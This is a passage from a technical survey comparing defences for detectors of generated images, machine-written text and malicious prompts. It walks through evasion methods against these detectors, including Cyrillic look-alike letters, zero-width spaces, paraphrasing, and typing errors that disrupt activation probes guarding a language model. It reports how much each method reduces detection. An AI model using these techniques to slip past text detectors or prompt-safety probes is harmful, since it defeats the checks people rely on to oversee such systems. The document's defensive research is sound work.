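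$$5 \cdot 10 + 20 \cdot 10^2 + 60 \cdot 10^3 + 120 \cdot 10^4 + 120 \cdot 10^5 = 13{,}262{,}050$$

A defender who makes four copies of each image covers at most 0.0025% of the unordered combinations for that image. With 100,000 training images, she draws 400,000 samples, so a typical combination comes up two or three times, each time on a different image. Augmentation therefore relies on the detector generalising across images and transformation strengths. This is often a reasonable assumption, since JPEG quality 70 does almost the same damage as quality 71, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

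The obvious ways of drawing combinations make some cases very rare. If the defender picks one of the eleven settings at random for each transformation, all five are active in 62% of samples and only one sample in 161,051 is an untouched image, so the detector would almost never train on an ordinary upload. If she switches each transformation on with a probability of one half, one sample in 32 is untouched, but all five occur together at full strength in only one sample in 3.2 million.

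Drawing the number of transformations first makes the mixture easier to control. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of generated images, processes its test images this way. It sorts 35 transformations into eleven groups, draws one to five groups for each image, picks one transformation from each drawn group, and applies them in random order. Medium strengths come up most often. A defender could do the same in training and leave a fixed share of the samples unchanged.

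Finally, unless a transformation can change the label of one class, she should apply it to good and bad items alike, for the same reason that she trains on packed copies of harmless programs. The classes can also differ in compression in the original data, and a detector that has learned this difference may do very well until someone compresses an image. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, corrected for such a bias in GenImage, a widely used collection of real and generated images, by compressing all its generated images at JPEG quality 96 before testing detectors on them.

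### Three objectives

Once she has a way of drawing samples, the defender can train the detector to minimise its average loss, its worst-case loss, or either of these plus a penalty for giving different scores to versions of the same item. The average objective is the formula given earlier for data augmentation, which takes the expected loss over transformations g drawn from D. The worst-case objective, used in adversarial training, replaces the expectation with a maximum over the set S of allowed transformations:

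$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{g \in S} \, L(f_\theta(g(x_i)),\, y_i)$$

The penalised version of the average objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\big[\,L(f_\theta(g(x_i)),\, y_i) + \lambda \, d\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(g(x_i))\big)\big]$$

Here d measures how far apart two scores are, for example by their squared difference, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives the average objective again.

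The choice can change the result. For example, suppose a generated image has four versions, the first being the original, and each version's loss is the negative logarithm of its score.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the four versions | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average loss | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Average loss with squared-difference penalty, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

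Detector A has the lower average loss, but at a threshold of 0.5 an attacker can evade it by submitting the fourth version. Detector B catches all four versions, and it is better under both the worst-case and penalised objectives.

The maximum loss over attack settings is difficult to compute. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang had little success with gradient-based methods because the loss varies irregularly with the attack parameter. The usual substitute is to train on the worst of k random settings, as Gandikota and colleagues did with ten rotations. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, training on the worst of ten took about six times as much computation as training on one random sample.

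### Augmentation against purpose-built networks

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) compared these objectives with each other and with networks designed around spatial symmetries. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each test image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

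| Network and training | House numbers, unaltered | House numbers, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rotations | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Ordinary, random samples | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Ordinary, random samples and penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, worst of ten and penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
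| Purpose-built, random samples | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

On both collections, detectors trained on random samples with the penalty did slightly better under attack than detectors trained on the worst of ten candidates without it, and their training took far less computation. Combining the penalty with the search for the worst candidate worked better still. Drawing 20 candidates instead of ten brought little further improvement and tripled the training time.

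With the penalty, the ordinary network also outperformed the purpose-built one under attack. This is good evidence for augmentation but weaker evidence against built-in invariance, because the purpose-built network's structure covers quarter turns, mirror images and shifts, whereas the attacker used rotations of up to 30 degrees. Without random rotations in training, the purpose-built network got only 16.9% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images right. Two other specialised designs scored 84.2% and 79.3% on house numbers, also below the penalised network. Yang and colleagues did not train any of the specialised networks with the penalty. They also chose the penalty's weight λ by accuracy on the attacked test images, which slightly favours the penalised networks, although many values of λ gave an improvement.

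Gandikota and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10 when they allowed rotation by any angle. Aligning each picture worked much better than training on the worst of ten rotations. The alignment covered the rotations they tested, apart from pixel errors, and the range of angles was also six times as wide as in the 2019 experiments.

Robust training raised accuracy on unaltered house numbers but lowered it on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They prove that if all versions of an image have the same label and the network can represent any invariant function, the detector with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest loss on unaltered images, given unlimited data. House numbers often tilt in real photographs, so rotated copies resemble images that the network will be given anyway. CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly upright, so a network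 with limited data and capacity has to use some of both on angles that seldom occur in the test set.

Bouchacourt and colleagues found that architecture contributed little to most invariances, which also favours augmentation. Even a convolutional network improved from 63.5% to 69.1% on ImageNet when they trained it on shifted images. Training without rotated copies made their networks less tolerant of rotation than they had been with random weights. But none of these architectures had built-in invariance, so the results don't bear on exact normalisation.

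The best argument for augmentation is that it can cover many kinds of transformation. Sehwag and colleagues trained one ImageNet network against 24 transformations, including rotation, noise, blur, snow and fog, applying one at random to each image at each training step. Average accuracy against an attacker who tried 50 settings of a single transformation rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Fog has no known canonical form, and designing a separate structure for each of the 24 transformations would take much longer than adding 24 functions to a training program.

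The network still failed on half of the attacked images, and the attacks never combined transformations. Sehwag and colleagues also found, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, that training on one random sample worked about as well as training on the worst of ten. In the table above, by contrast, the worst of ten was 12.9 percentage points better on CIFAR-10, so the defender can't assume that one random sample will be enough. She can start with random samples and a penalty, then search for the worst samples if an attacker who tries many settings still succeeds much more often than one who tries a single random setting.

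### Data and computation

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, calculated how much augmentation can reduce the number of labelled examples needed for training. They start from the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of candidate detectors is. It is the largest number of items for which the set contains a detector for every possible labelling. The number of examples needed to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

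If an attacker can rotate each of k upright images to n different angles, a network flexible enough to label all nk resulting pictures in any way has VC dimension nk on them. With full augmentation, one labelled version of an image determines the label of all n rotations, so the dimension that governs how much data is needed falls to k. For 360 angles, this cuts the data needed by a factor of about 360. Building in the invariance also reduces the dimension to k, because an invariant network must give every version of an image the same label. In this example, neither defence needs less data than the other.

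Augmentation does not always use everything the defender knows. In another of their examples, the items are the numbers from 1 to 2d and their negatives, and the transformation flips the sign. Each candidate detector flags exactly d of the positive numbers and none of the negative ones. The defender knows that flipping the sign never changes the correct label of an item that actually occurs. Since every candidate leaves −3 unflagged, the correct label for 3 must also be "unflagged" if 3 occurs at all. The defender can work this out for every number without any labelled examples. Augmented training applies the invariance only to items in the training set. It must still choose a candidate that flags d positive numbers, and it needs a number of examples proportional to d to avoid flagging those that occur.

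Shao and colleagues describe a method that needs nearly the fewest examples possible, but it must build a new prediction rule for each item it receives. Their result shows that augmentation can waste information, but it does not show that a practical alternative would do better on real data.

Augmentation can even increase the amount of data needed if no candidate detector gives all versions of a sample the same label. Suppose every photograph of a land bird has a land background, every photograph of a water bird has a water background, and the candidate classifiers look only at the background. One labelled photograph is enough to choose the right classifier. If augmentation swaps the backgrounds but keeps the labels, each bird appears once on land and once on water, and no candidate fits the data. Shao and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can then be arbitrarily larger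 than in ordinary training, unless the method keeps track of which samples are originals.

They measure error only on the original kind of photograph, though. An attacker who can swap backgrounds would immediately defeat the background classifier, however few training examples it needed. For a defender, this case is mainly a reason to check that the detector has the features and capacity to score all versions correctly. A large neural network usually has the capacity, but a small classifier on a few hand-picked features may not.

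Built-in invariance can have an advantage in computation even where it has none in data. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how solid objects move when they fall and collide. If the whole scene is rotated, shifted or mirrored, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction changes in the same way. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one that had this equivariance built in.

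The first experiment used a fixed amount of training computation and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network did better than the standard one when data was scarce, but augmentation closed the gap if the standard network made enough passes over the data. The second experiment used practically unlimited data and varied the computation by a factor of 1,000. The equivariant network had a lower error at every amount of computation, and its advantage stayed about the same as computation increased.

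Those budgets count theoretical arithmetic operations, but the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and two networks with the same nominal budget could differ as much as tenfold in training time. The task also had exact symmetries and no attacker. Brehmer and colleagues note that developers of influential models of protein folding and molecular shape replaced equivariant designs with ordinary networks and augmentation, because the equivariant designs brought no benefit. A defender whose transformation has an exact description should therefore compare training times on her own hardware before assuming that either approach is faster.

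### Averaging an augmented detector

If the transformations form a small group, such as quarter turns, the defender can combine augmentation with built-in invariance by training on transformed samples and then averaging the detector's scores over all versions of an item. The averaged score is exactly invariant. By Jensen's inequality, averaging cannot raise the expected loss on randomly transformed items, provided that the loss is convex and the transformations do not change the label.

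A loss is convex in the score if the loss of an average score is never higher than the average of the separate losses. The logarithmic loss and the squared error both meet this condition. Let G be a group with |G| members, f the augmented detector, and F(x) the average of f(g(x)) over all g in G. For every item x with label y, Jensen's inequality gives

$$L(F(x),\, y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} L(f(g(x)),\, y)$$

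The right-hand side is the loss that augmentation minimises when it draws g uniformly from the whole group. Now let R(f) be the expected loss of f when a random member of G transforms each item. Taking the expectation of the right-hand side over all items gives R(f). Since F gives every version of an item the same score, its expected loss is the same with or without the transformation, so the expectation of the left-hand side is R(F). Therefore

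$$R(F) \le R(f)$$

Training with augmentation keeps R(f) low, and averaging can only keep it the same or lower it further.

The inequality does not extend to the share of items caught, because whether an item passes a threshold is not a convex function of its score. In the earlier example, a generated image scored 0.9 when upright and 0.1 at the other three quarter turns. Averaging lowered the mean logarithmic loss over the four versions from 1.75 to 1.20, but it made the detector miss all four versions instead of three. The loss on the upright image also rose, from 0.11 to 1.20. Augmented training usually makes such large differences between versions less common, which is one reason to train this way before averaging.

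The argument also depends on the attack parameter being random. If an attacker chooses the worst value, a low average loss gives the augmented detector itself little protection. With 10,000 settings, an average loss of 0.01 could come from a loss of 100 at one setting and zero at all the others. The attacker's choice has no effect on the full average F, but it can still affect an average over a sample of the group, and the inequality does not bound that average's worst case.

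When the transformations do not form a group, averaging over them does not produce an invariant detector, even if the defender includes every setting. Suppose she averages over several qualities of JPEG compression. If the attacker has already compressed the image, the detector receives copies that have been compressed twice, and these usually differ from anything a single compression would produce. A low loss on images compressed once is weak evidence of a low loss on these copies, so she has to include repeated compression in training.

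### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of generated images often rely on fine patterns that the generator leaves among neighbouring pixels. Compression and blur destroy or rearrange these patterns. Images go through both whenever people share them online, so a detector may fail even without a deliberate attack.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested four detectors trained without any such processing. They measured average precision, which summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged images that really are generated. Guessing would score about 50% on GenImage, the dataset they used, because half of its images are generated.

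| Detector | Unaltered | Rotation by 45 degrees | Reduced to 75% size | JPEG quality 95 | JPEG quality 75 | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 95.8% | 90.2% | 83.6% | 56.1% | 48.7% | 62.9% |
| FerretNet | 99.0% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 60.8% | 49.6% | 71.0% |
| Effort | 97.9% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 82.4% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| RippleNet | 99.7% | 98.7% | 96.6% | 67.5% | 54.8% | 74.3% |

Rotation had little effect on most of the detectors, but compression at quality 95, which few people would notice, removed most of three detectors' advantage over guessing. Effort held up best. It starts from a large pre-trained model that also captures what an image shows, while the others concentrate on small differences between pixels. GenImage's compression bias may explain part of the drop, since a detector that has learned to associate a lack of compression with generated images will fail once those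 images are compressed too.

Adding compression to the training data helps, but the choice of samples still matters. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) compared three sets of augmentations on the same data. Their benchmark orders 36 image generators by release date. They train a detector on images from the earlier generators and test it on images from the next four. Before testing, they process the images roughly as social media sites do, with up to three rounds of compression.

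The first set of augmentations combined strong changes, such as heavy noise, loss of colour and missing patches, with one round of compression. The second used milder changes with one round of compression, and the third used the same milder changes with up to three rounds. The table gives the AUROC on the next four generators, averaged over all steps of the benchmark.

| Pre-trained model | Strong changes, one compression | Mild changes, one compression | Mild changes, up to three compressions |
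|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.956 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.948 |
| ResNet-50 CLIP | 0.851 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.902 |
| Average | 0.901 | 0.923 | 0.933 |

All four models did best with the third set, although for DINOv2 the advantage of repeated compression was within the variation between training runs. The comparison favours the two milder sets because Pellegrini and colleagues derived both from the processing the benchmark applies in testing. It therefore measures the benefit of knowing the attacker's transformations and copying them closely. A defender who guesses the wrong processing should expect a smaller gain.

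They also varied the number of transformed copies per image, using the first set of augmentations. The average AUROC rose from 0.817 with one copy to 0.901 with four and 0.937 with sixteen. However, training four times on the same four copies also gave 0.937, so the improvement beyond four copies came from longer training, and more varied copies gave no measurable benefit. This is reassuring given the coverage problem, because the detectors evidently learned about compression from many different images and did not need to see each image at every setting. Better augmentations also reduced the training needed. With four copies, the third set did about as well as the first set did with twelve.

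Training on samples found by searching for ones the detector finds difficult can improve it more than training on further random samples. Cao and colleagues started with a detector whose balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and generated images) was 62.9% over five benchmarks. Training on additional images from the same generator raised this to 67.5%, and training on versions of those images with pixels altered to mislead the detector raised it to 70.6%. Their method, PROBE, adjusts the generator itself until it produces images that the detector classifies as real, with a penalty that keeps them close to the generator's normal output. Training on these images raised balanced accuracy to 76.0%.

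PROBE follows the same logic as the worst-case objective, but searches over what the generator can produce instead of over changes to a finished image. On a larger set of seven benchmarks, the first round added 14.6 percentage points, while the second and third added 1.3 and 0.7. A version built on DINOv2 kept balanced accuracy above 90% under strong blur, compression at quality 65 and reduction to half size, each applied separately.

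Longer chains of processing remain a problem. Gushchin and colleagues further trained existing detectors on 1.1 million images from REALIS, with compression, blur, noise, cropping and colour changes as augmentations. They then tested the detectors on real and generated images chosen to be similar in content and quality, both before and after applying the chains of one to five transformations described earlier. Some of these transformations were absent from training.

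| Detector | Original, unprocessed images | Original, processed images | Retrained, unprocessed images | Retrained, processed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| DRCT | 0.656 | 0.535 | 0.826 | 0.685 |
| RINE | 0.547 | 0.443 | 0.851 | 0.634 |
| SPAI | 0.737 | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.594 |

On processed images, the best original conventional detector had an AUROC of only 0.550, while the best retrained detector, UFD, had 0.752. Retraining added both new images and augmentation, and Gushchin and colleagues did not report results without augmentation, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. All four retrained detectors did about equally well on unprocessed images, but processing lowered their AUROCs by amounts ranging from 0.071 for UFD to 0.233 for SPAI, so performance on unprocessed images is a poor guide for choosing between them.

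Processing also made the detectors flag more real photographs as generated. Repeated compression mainly caused them to miss generated images, but compression by neural networks, a newer alternative to JPEG, mainly caused false alarms. The defender therefore needs processed photographs both to train the detector and to set its threshold, since a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unprocessed photographs may flag many more once people have shared them.

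## Text and prompt detectors: normalising, augmenting and redesigning compared

Researchers have tried normalisation, augmentation and redesign on text detectors, often against the same attacks, so these defences are easier to compare for text than for images. A lookup table can undo look-alike letters but not a paraphrase, so a text detector usually needs more than one defence.

### What a character edit does to the detector's input

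Most text detectors rely on a language model. Before the model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, and replaces each piece with its number. Common English words usually have their own entry, so "score" might be a single token. If an attacker replaces its c with the Cyrillic с, which looks the same to a reader, no entry matches the whole word any more. The tokeniser may then cut it into "s", one or two rare tokens for the Cyrillic letter, and "ore", so the detector receives several unrelated numbers instead of the usual one.

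The effect on the score depends on how the detector works. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and treats predictable text as machine-written. Look-alike letters produce rare tokens, which make a text less predictable, and in the original RAID tests Dugan and colleagues found that these letters cut the accuracy of Binoculars from 79.6% to 37.7%. But when they used Binoculars as a baseline in their 2025 contest, invisible characters called zero-width spaces raised its detection rate from 79.0% to 99.1%. The RAID attack puts a zero-width space before and after every visible character, and a language model can probably predict such a regular pattern easily.

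Character edits can also cause errors that go unnoticed. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a detector that judges a text by its sequence of verbs. When they replaced letters at a rate of 30%, the program that extracts the verbs failed outright on only 5.2% of texts. But the verbs it found before and after the attack had an average overlap of just 0.30 (1 means identical sets and 0 means no verb in common), and the program gave no warning of the change.

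### Undoing the edits

Unicode can often encode what a reader sees as the same text in several ways. The é in "café" can be one character, or a plain e followed by a separate accent. The standard therefore defines four normalisation forms, each of which picks one encoding. NFC joins letters and accents where it can, and NFD splits them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace variants such as ligatures and full-width letters with ordinary characters. This replacement loses some information. For example, "2²" becomes "22".

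Suppose an attacker alters "fine score" by replacing "fi" with a ligature (U+FB01), replacing the c and e of "score" with Cyrillic letters (U+0441 and U+0435), and inserting a zero-width space (U+200B) after the o. None of the four Unicode normalisation forms maps Cyrillic letters to their Latin look-alikes or deletes zero-width spaces, so the defender needs two further steps to do so.

| Stage | First word | Second word |
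|---|---|---|
| Original | f i n e | s c o r e |
| After the attack | U+FB01 n e | s U+0441 o U+200B r U+0435 |
| After NFKC | f i n e | s U+0441 o U+200B r U+0435 |
| After deleting invisible characters | f i n e | s U+0441 o r U+0435 |
| After mapping look-alikes | f i n e | s c o r e |

The last row is identical to the first, so the tokeniser produces the original tokens and any detector gives the original score, provided the table lists every look-alike the attacker used.

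A detector built on a language model trained on ordinary English needs a look-alike table that leaves English letters unchanged. The Unicode Consortium designed its skeleton procedure for comparing names, and its table replaces even the ordinary letter m with rn, which looks similar in many fonts. The skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern". With this table, the model would receive odd tokens for every word containing m, even in texts that nobody had attacked.

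Even a narrow mapping table can damage legitimate text, because replacing the Cyrillic а, е, о and с in a Russian quotation with Latin letters would garble it. The defender could map only words that mix the two alphabets, but this would miss words such as "cope", which an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic letters. It is safer to use the language of the surrounding passage to decide which words to map.

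Creanga and Dinu measured the effect of such a table on a RoBERTa detector trained on M4, a collection of human-written and machine-written texts. When they replaced letters with look-alikes at a rate of 5%, or about 15 letters per text, 13% of the machine-written texts evaded detection. Evasion rose to 32% at a replacement rate of 10% and levelled off at 41% for replacement rates of 20% and above. NFKC did not reduce this 41% evasion rate, but mapping common look-alikes to Latin letters before tokenisation reduced it to 2%.

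The detector behind these evasion rates wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at its default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. The mapping should still help a better detector, because a text restored to its original characters gets its original score at any threshold.

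Their results on paraphrasing are less likely to carry over. Only 5% of the machine-written texts evaded the detector after three rounds of rewriting by a language model, and only 2% did after translation into French, then German and back into English. A detector that flags most formal writing will also flag most paraphrases, so these figures don't show that paraphrasing is harmless.

### Eleven attacks that every team knew

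In 2025, Dugan and colleagues ran a broader comparison, a contest on RAID to which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The test texts came from eleven language models and covered eight kinds of writing, such as news, recipes and poetry, all of which also appeared in the training data. The organisers measured TPR at 5% FPR, with a separate threshold for each kind of writing. This gives the detectors an advantage they may not have in use, since a defender may not know what kind of text she has received.

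The three hardest attacks on average were look-alike letters, paraphrase and synonyms. Dugan and colleagues explain in the benchmark's documentation that the look-alike attack replaces every occurrence of 22 letters, counting capitals separately. The paraphrase attack rewrites the whole text with a model built to evade detectors. The synonym attack swaps words for likely alternatives with a similar meaning and the same part of speech.

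The table compares the average over all entries and four baseline detectors with the best versions from the two leading teams, Leidos and Pangram.

| Attack | Average | Leidos | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 49.2% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Paraphrase | 60.6% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| Synonyms | 61.3% | 98.6% | 96.2% |
| Changed capitals | 64.1% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
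| Extra spaces | 64.2% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Deleted articles | 65.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Misspellings | 66.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 67.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 67.9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Changed digits | 67.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| British spelling | 68.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Look-alike letters have the lowest average, even though any team could have used the attack code to build a short table that reversed the attack exactly. The average is probably low more because many teams didn't use such a table than because the attack is hard to counter. One entry, from a team that neither trained on RAID nor cleaned its input, caught only 3.0% of texts with look-alike letters. Even with the attack code, a defender can't reverse paraphrasing or synonym swaps.

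The two leading teams used different defences. *Leidos at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Edikala, Katsios and colleagues, 2025) describes the Leidos team's entries, which were four versions of a small language model trained on RAID. The organisers mention no normalisation step in this system. RAID's training data include attacked texts, so Leidos's defence was presumably a form of augmentation. Pangram normalised all incoming text and augmented its training data heavily. It then retrained its detector on the RAID texts that the detector had got most wrong, together with their human-written counterparts.

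Pangram's results on four of the attacks suggest that it used exact normalisation. Its detection rate was 99.3% on each of zero-width spaces, extra spaces, changed capitals and extra paragraph breaks, the same as with no attack. Leidos's rate fell by 6.6 percentage points with zero-width spaces. But on look-alike letters, which a table can also undo, Pangram dropped to 91.9% while Leidos reached 97.3%. Pangram's normalisation may have removed invisible characters but missed some or all of the look-alikes, as NFKC would. Leidos's result shows that a team can do well on look-alikes without normalising, although the organisers call this difficult.

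The comparison can't show which defence is better, because the teams also used different models and training data. Even Leidos's four versions differed more from each other than the best of them did from Pangram's. Two of the four sorted texts into two classes, and the other two used more. Within each pair, one version used class weighting, which adjusts how much each class counts in training to make up for the shortage of human-written texts.

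| Leidos version | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, no weighting | 86.1% | 78.8% | 94.8% |
| Two classes, weighting | 93.6% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Several classes, no weighting | 94.7% | 90.9% | 94.8% |
| Several classes, weighting | 97.3% | 92.7% | 92.3% |

Neither setting is obviously related to look-alike letters, yet detection of that attack varied by 11.2 percentage points, about twice the gap between the teams. The version that did best on look-alikes and zero-width spaces did worst on paraphrases.

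The team CNLP-NITS-PP applied normalisation by training a classifier to recognise attacked texts, cleaning the texts it picked out, and passing them to a detector. One entry built this way caught 46.7% of unaltered texts and the same share under five of the attacks, including zero-width spaces and changed capitals. The cleaning step or the tokeniser had evidently removed these edits completely. But this invariance only preserved a poor detection rate, since another detector from the same team caught 90.5% of unaltered texts. The entry's detection rate also fell to 20.8% on look-alike letters and 18.0% on paraphrases.

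The detectors may do worse elsewhere than even their best results suggest. In RAID, for example, all the machine-written recipes had numbered steps, while none of the human-written ones did. When Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of these giveaways and retrained a RoBERTa detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

### Using the size of the correction as evidence

Normalisation normally discards the information that someone has altered a text. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, give this information to the detector instead. They call their method PIFE, for Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering. It has three steps:

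1. Normalise the text X to obtain a cleaned version X′.
2. Measure how far apart X and X′ are, using the number of character edits between them, the overlap of their vocabularies, the similarity of their meanings according to a language model, and two measures of changed wording.
3. Give the classifier these measurements together with the tokens of X.

In the earlier example, turning the attacked string back into "fine score" takes five edits: two for the ligature, one for each Cyrillic letter, and one for the zero-width space. An unaltered "fine score" needs none. The classifier can learn that large corrections are more common in machine-written texts, without information about which attack was used.

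Despite its name, PIFE is not invariant. The altered and unaltered strings have the same canonical form, but the classifier receives different tokens and measurements for each, so it can give them different scores. PIFE therefore offers no guarantee, even against edits that the normaliser undoes perfectly. In the defence suggested earlier for look-alikes in sender names, a higher count of replaced letters can't lower the score. PIFE has no such constraint, so an attacker might find an edit whose correction is the right size to lower the score.

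PIFE did far better than adversarial training in tests by Teja and colleagues, who used 1,087 human-written news texts and 14,131 texts from 13 language models. Both detectors started from the language model ModernBERT, which after ordinary training had a TPR of 94.3% at 1% FPR on unaltered texts. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR under attack.

| Attack | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
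| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Look-alike letters | 43.5% | 92.1% |
| Mixed character edits | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Mixed word edits | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed sentence edits | 48.8% | 82.6% |

They conclude that adversarial training withstands simple noise but fails against attacks that rewrite whole sentences while keeping the meaning, which reduced its TPR to 48.8%. Their table only partly supports this, since its lowest figure, 43.5%, is for look-alike letters, which leave the wording unchanged. At 5% FPR, the adversarially trained detector caught 74.3% of texts with look-alikes, while Leidos's best version caught 97.3%. RAID has far more attacked texts to train on, which may explain much of the difference, but the two tests also used different texts and models.

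Adversarial training may still have helped a lot. Binoculars, which had no special training, caught 85.7% of unaltered texts at a 1% false positive rate but only 0.5% after mixed sentence edits. Teja and colleagues don't report how ModernBERT performs under attack after ordinary training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

PIFE's advantage is also uncertain. The test set is a tenth of the data, so it has only about 109 human-written texts. A 1% FPR therefore allows one false positive, and a single unusual text can move the threshold. PIFE also raised detection of paraphrases by 34 percentage points, although it is unclear what a normaliser corrects in a fluent paraphrase. The improvement on look-alike letters is easier to explain, because correcting them reveals the attack directly.

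In the adversarial training set, Teja and colleagues altered only machine-written texts. A classifier trained on such data may learn to treat corrections as a sign of machine writing, and so flag an honest author who copied text from a PDF, which can contain ligatures and invisible hyphens. A defender who uses PIFE should therefore add similar alterations to human-written training texts. The defender should also expect attackers to look for edits that the normaliser doesn't correct, since these leave no trace in the measurements. Teja and colleagues list attacks that deliberately keep the measurements small as future work.

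They also compared PIFE with a simple form of adversarial training, in which they generated all the altered texts before training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, argue that detectors trained on a fixed set of attacks generalise poorly to others. In their method, GREATER, an adversary and a detector train together. The adversary estimates which words matter most to the detector and replaces them one at a time until the text passes as human-written. It then restores every word whose replacement was unnecessary. The detector trains on the resulting texts, which become harder to detect as the adversary improves.

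Across 16 kinds of attack, the average success rate against the GREATER detector was 5.53%. This was only 0.67 percentage points lower than for the best earlier defence, so joint training brought a small gain. The figure is not comparable with PIFE's because it measures attack success rather than TPR at a fixed FPR.

### Changing where a prompt detector reads

A company that runs a language model can detect malicious prompts with a probe, a small classifier that analyses the model's internal activations instead of the text itself. The probe adds little computation because the model already produces these activations when it processes a user's message. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors can disrupt such a probe even when the language model still interprets the message correctly.

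They trained probes on 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets, using activations from the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. The basic probe is a linear classifier that uses only the activations at the last token of the user's message. To test it, they made an average of 3.3 character edits per message, mostly near the end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. The probe's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. At 5% FPR it fell by only 2.8 percentage points, and AUROC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, so a defender who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

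The errors rarely changed what the user was asking for. Another language model compared 594 pairs of responses to clean and altered prompts and judged that the responding model had understood the same request in 94.6% of them. The label therefore usually stays correct, but normalising can't reliably restore the intended text, because a spelling corrector has to guess whether someone who typed "form" meant "from". Instead of normalising, David and colleagues compared augmentation with two changes to the probe's design.

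Both design changes rely on typing errors having mostly local effects. An error rotates the activation vector at the altered token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but about ten tokens later the change is less than 15% as large. An error in the last word therefore has its largest effect at the position the basic probe reads. A larger network reading the same position lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so greater capacity did not help.

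One change is to pool information from many positions, so that a few disturbed activations matter less. The other is to have the probe read the activations at the end of about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text, which the defender adds after the user's message. The system discards this text before the model answers, so the conversation is unaffected. The table gives the loss of TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points, for errors near the end of the message and for errors in every second word.

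| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last token only, with augmentation | 3.7 | – |
| Readout moved past added text | 0.6 | – |
| Average over the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network at every token, then average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Weighted average over all tokens (attention) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Largest values over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

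Augmentation recovered about 70% of the original loss without lowering the TPR on clean prompts. David and colleagues gave each training prompt a random combination of one to four kinds of error, then tested the probe on a fixed combination of five edits. Part of the remaining loss could come from that mismatch, but the probe also had trouble with some single errors it had trained on, with TPRs ranging from 93.8% to 98.0% depending on the error. Augmentation did not change the readout position, which was the most exposed one, and a linear classifier can only partly compensate for that.

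Moving the readout left a much smaller loss than augmentation did, and it raised the TPR on clean prompts to 99.3%. It also doesn't require the defender to guess which errors users will make. But it gives no guarantee, because the disturbance fades with distance but never disappears. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

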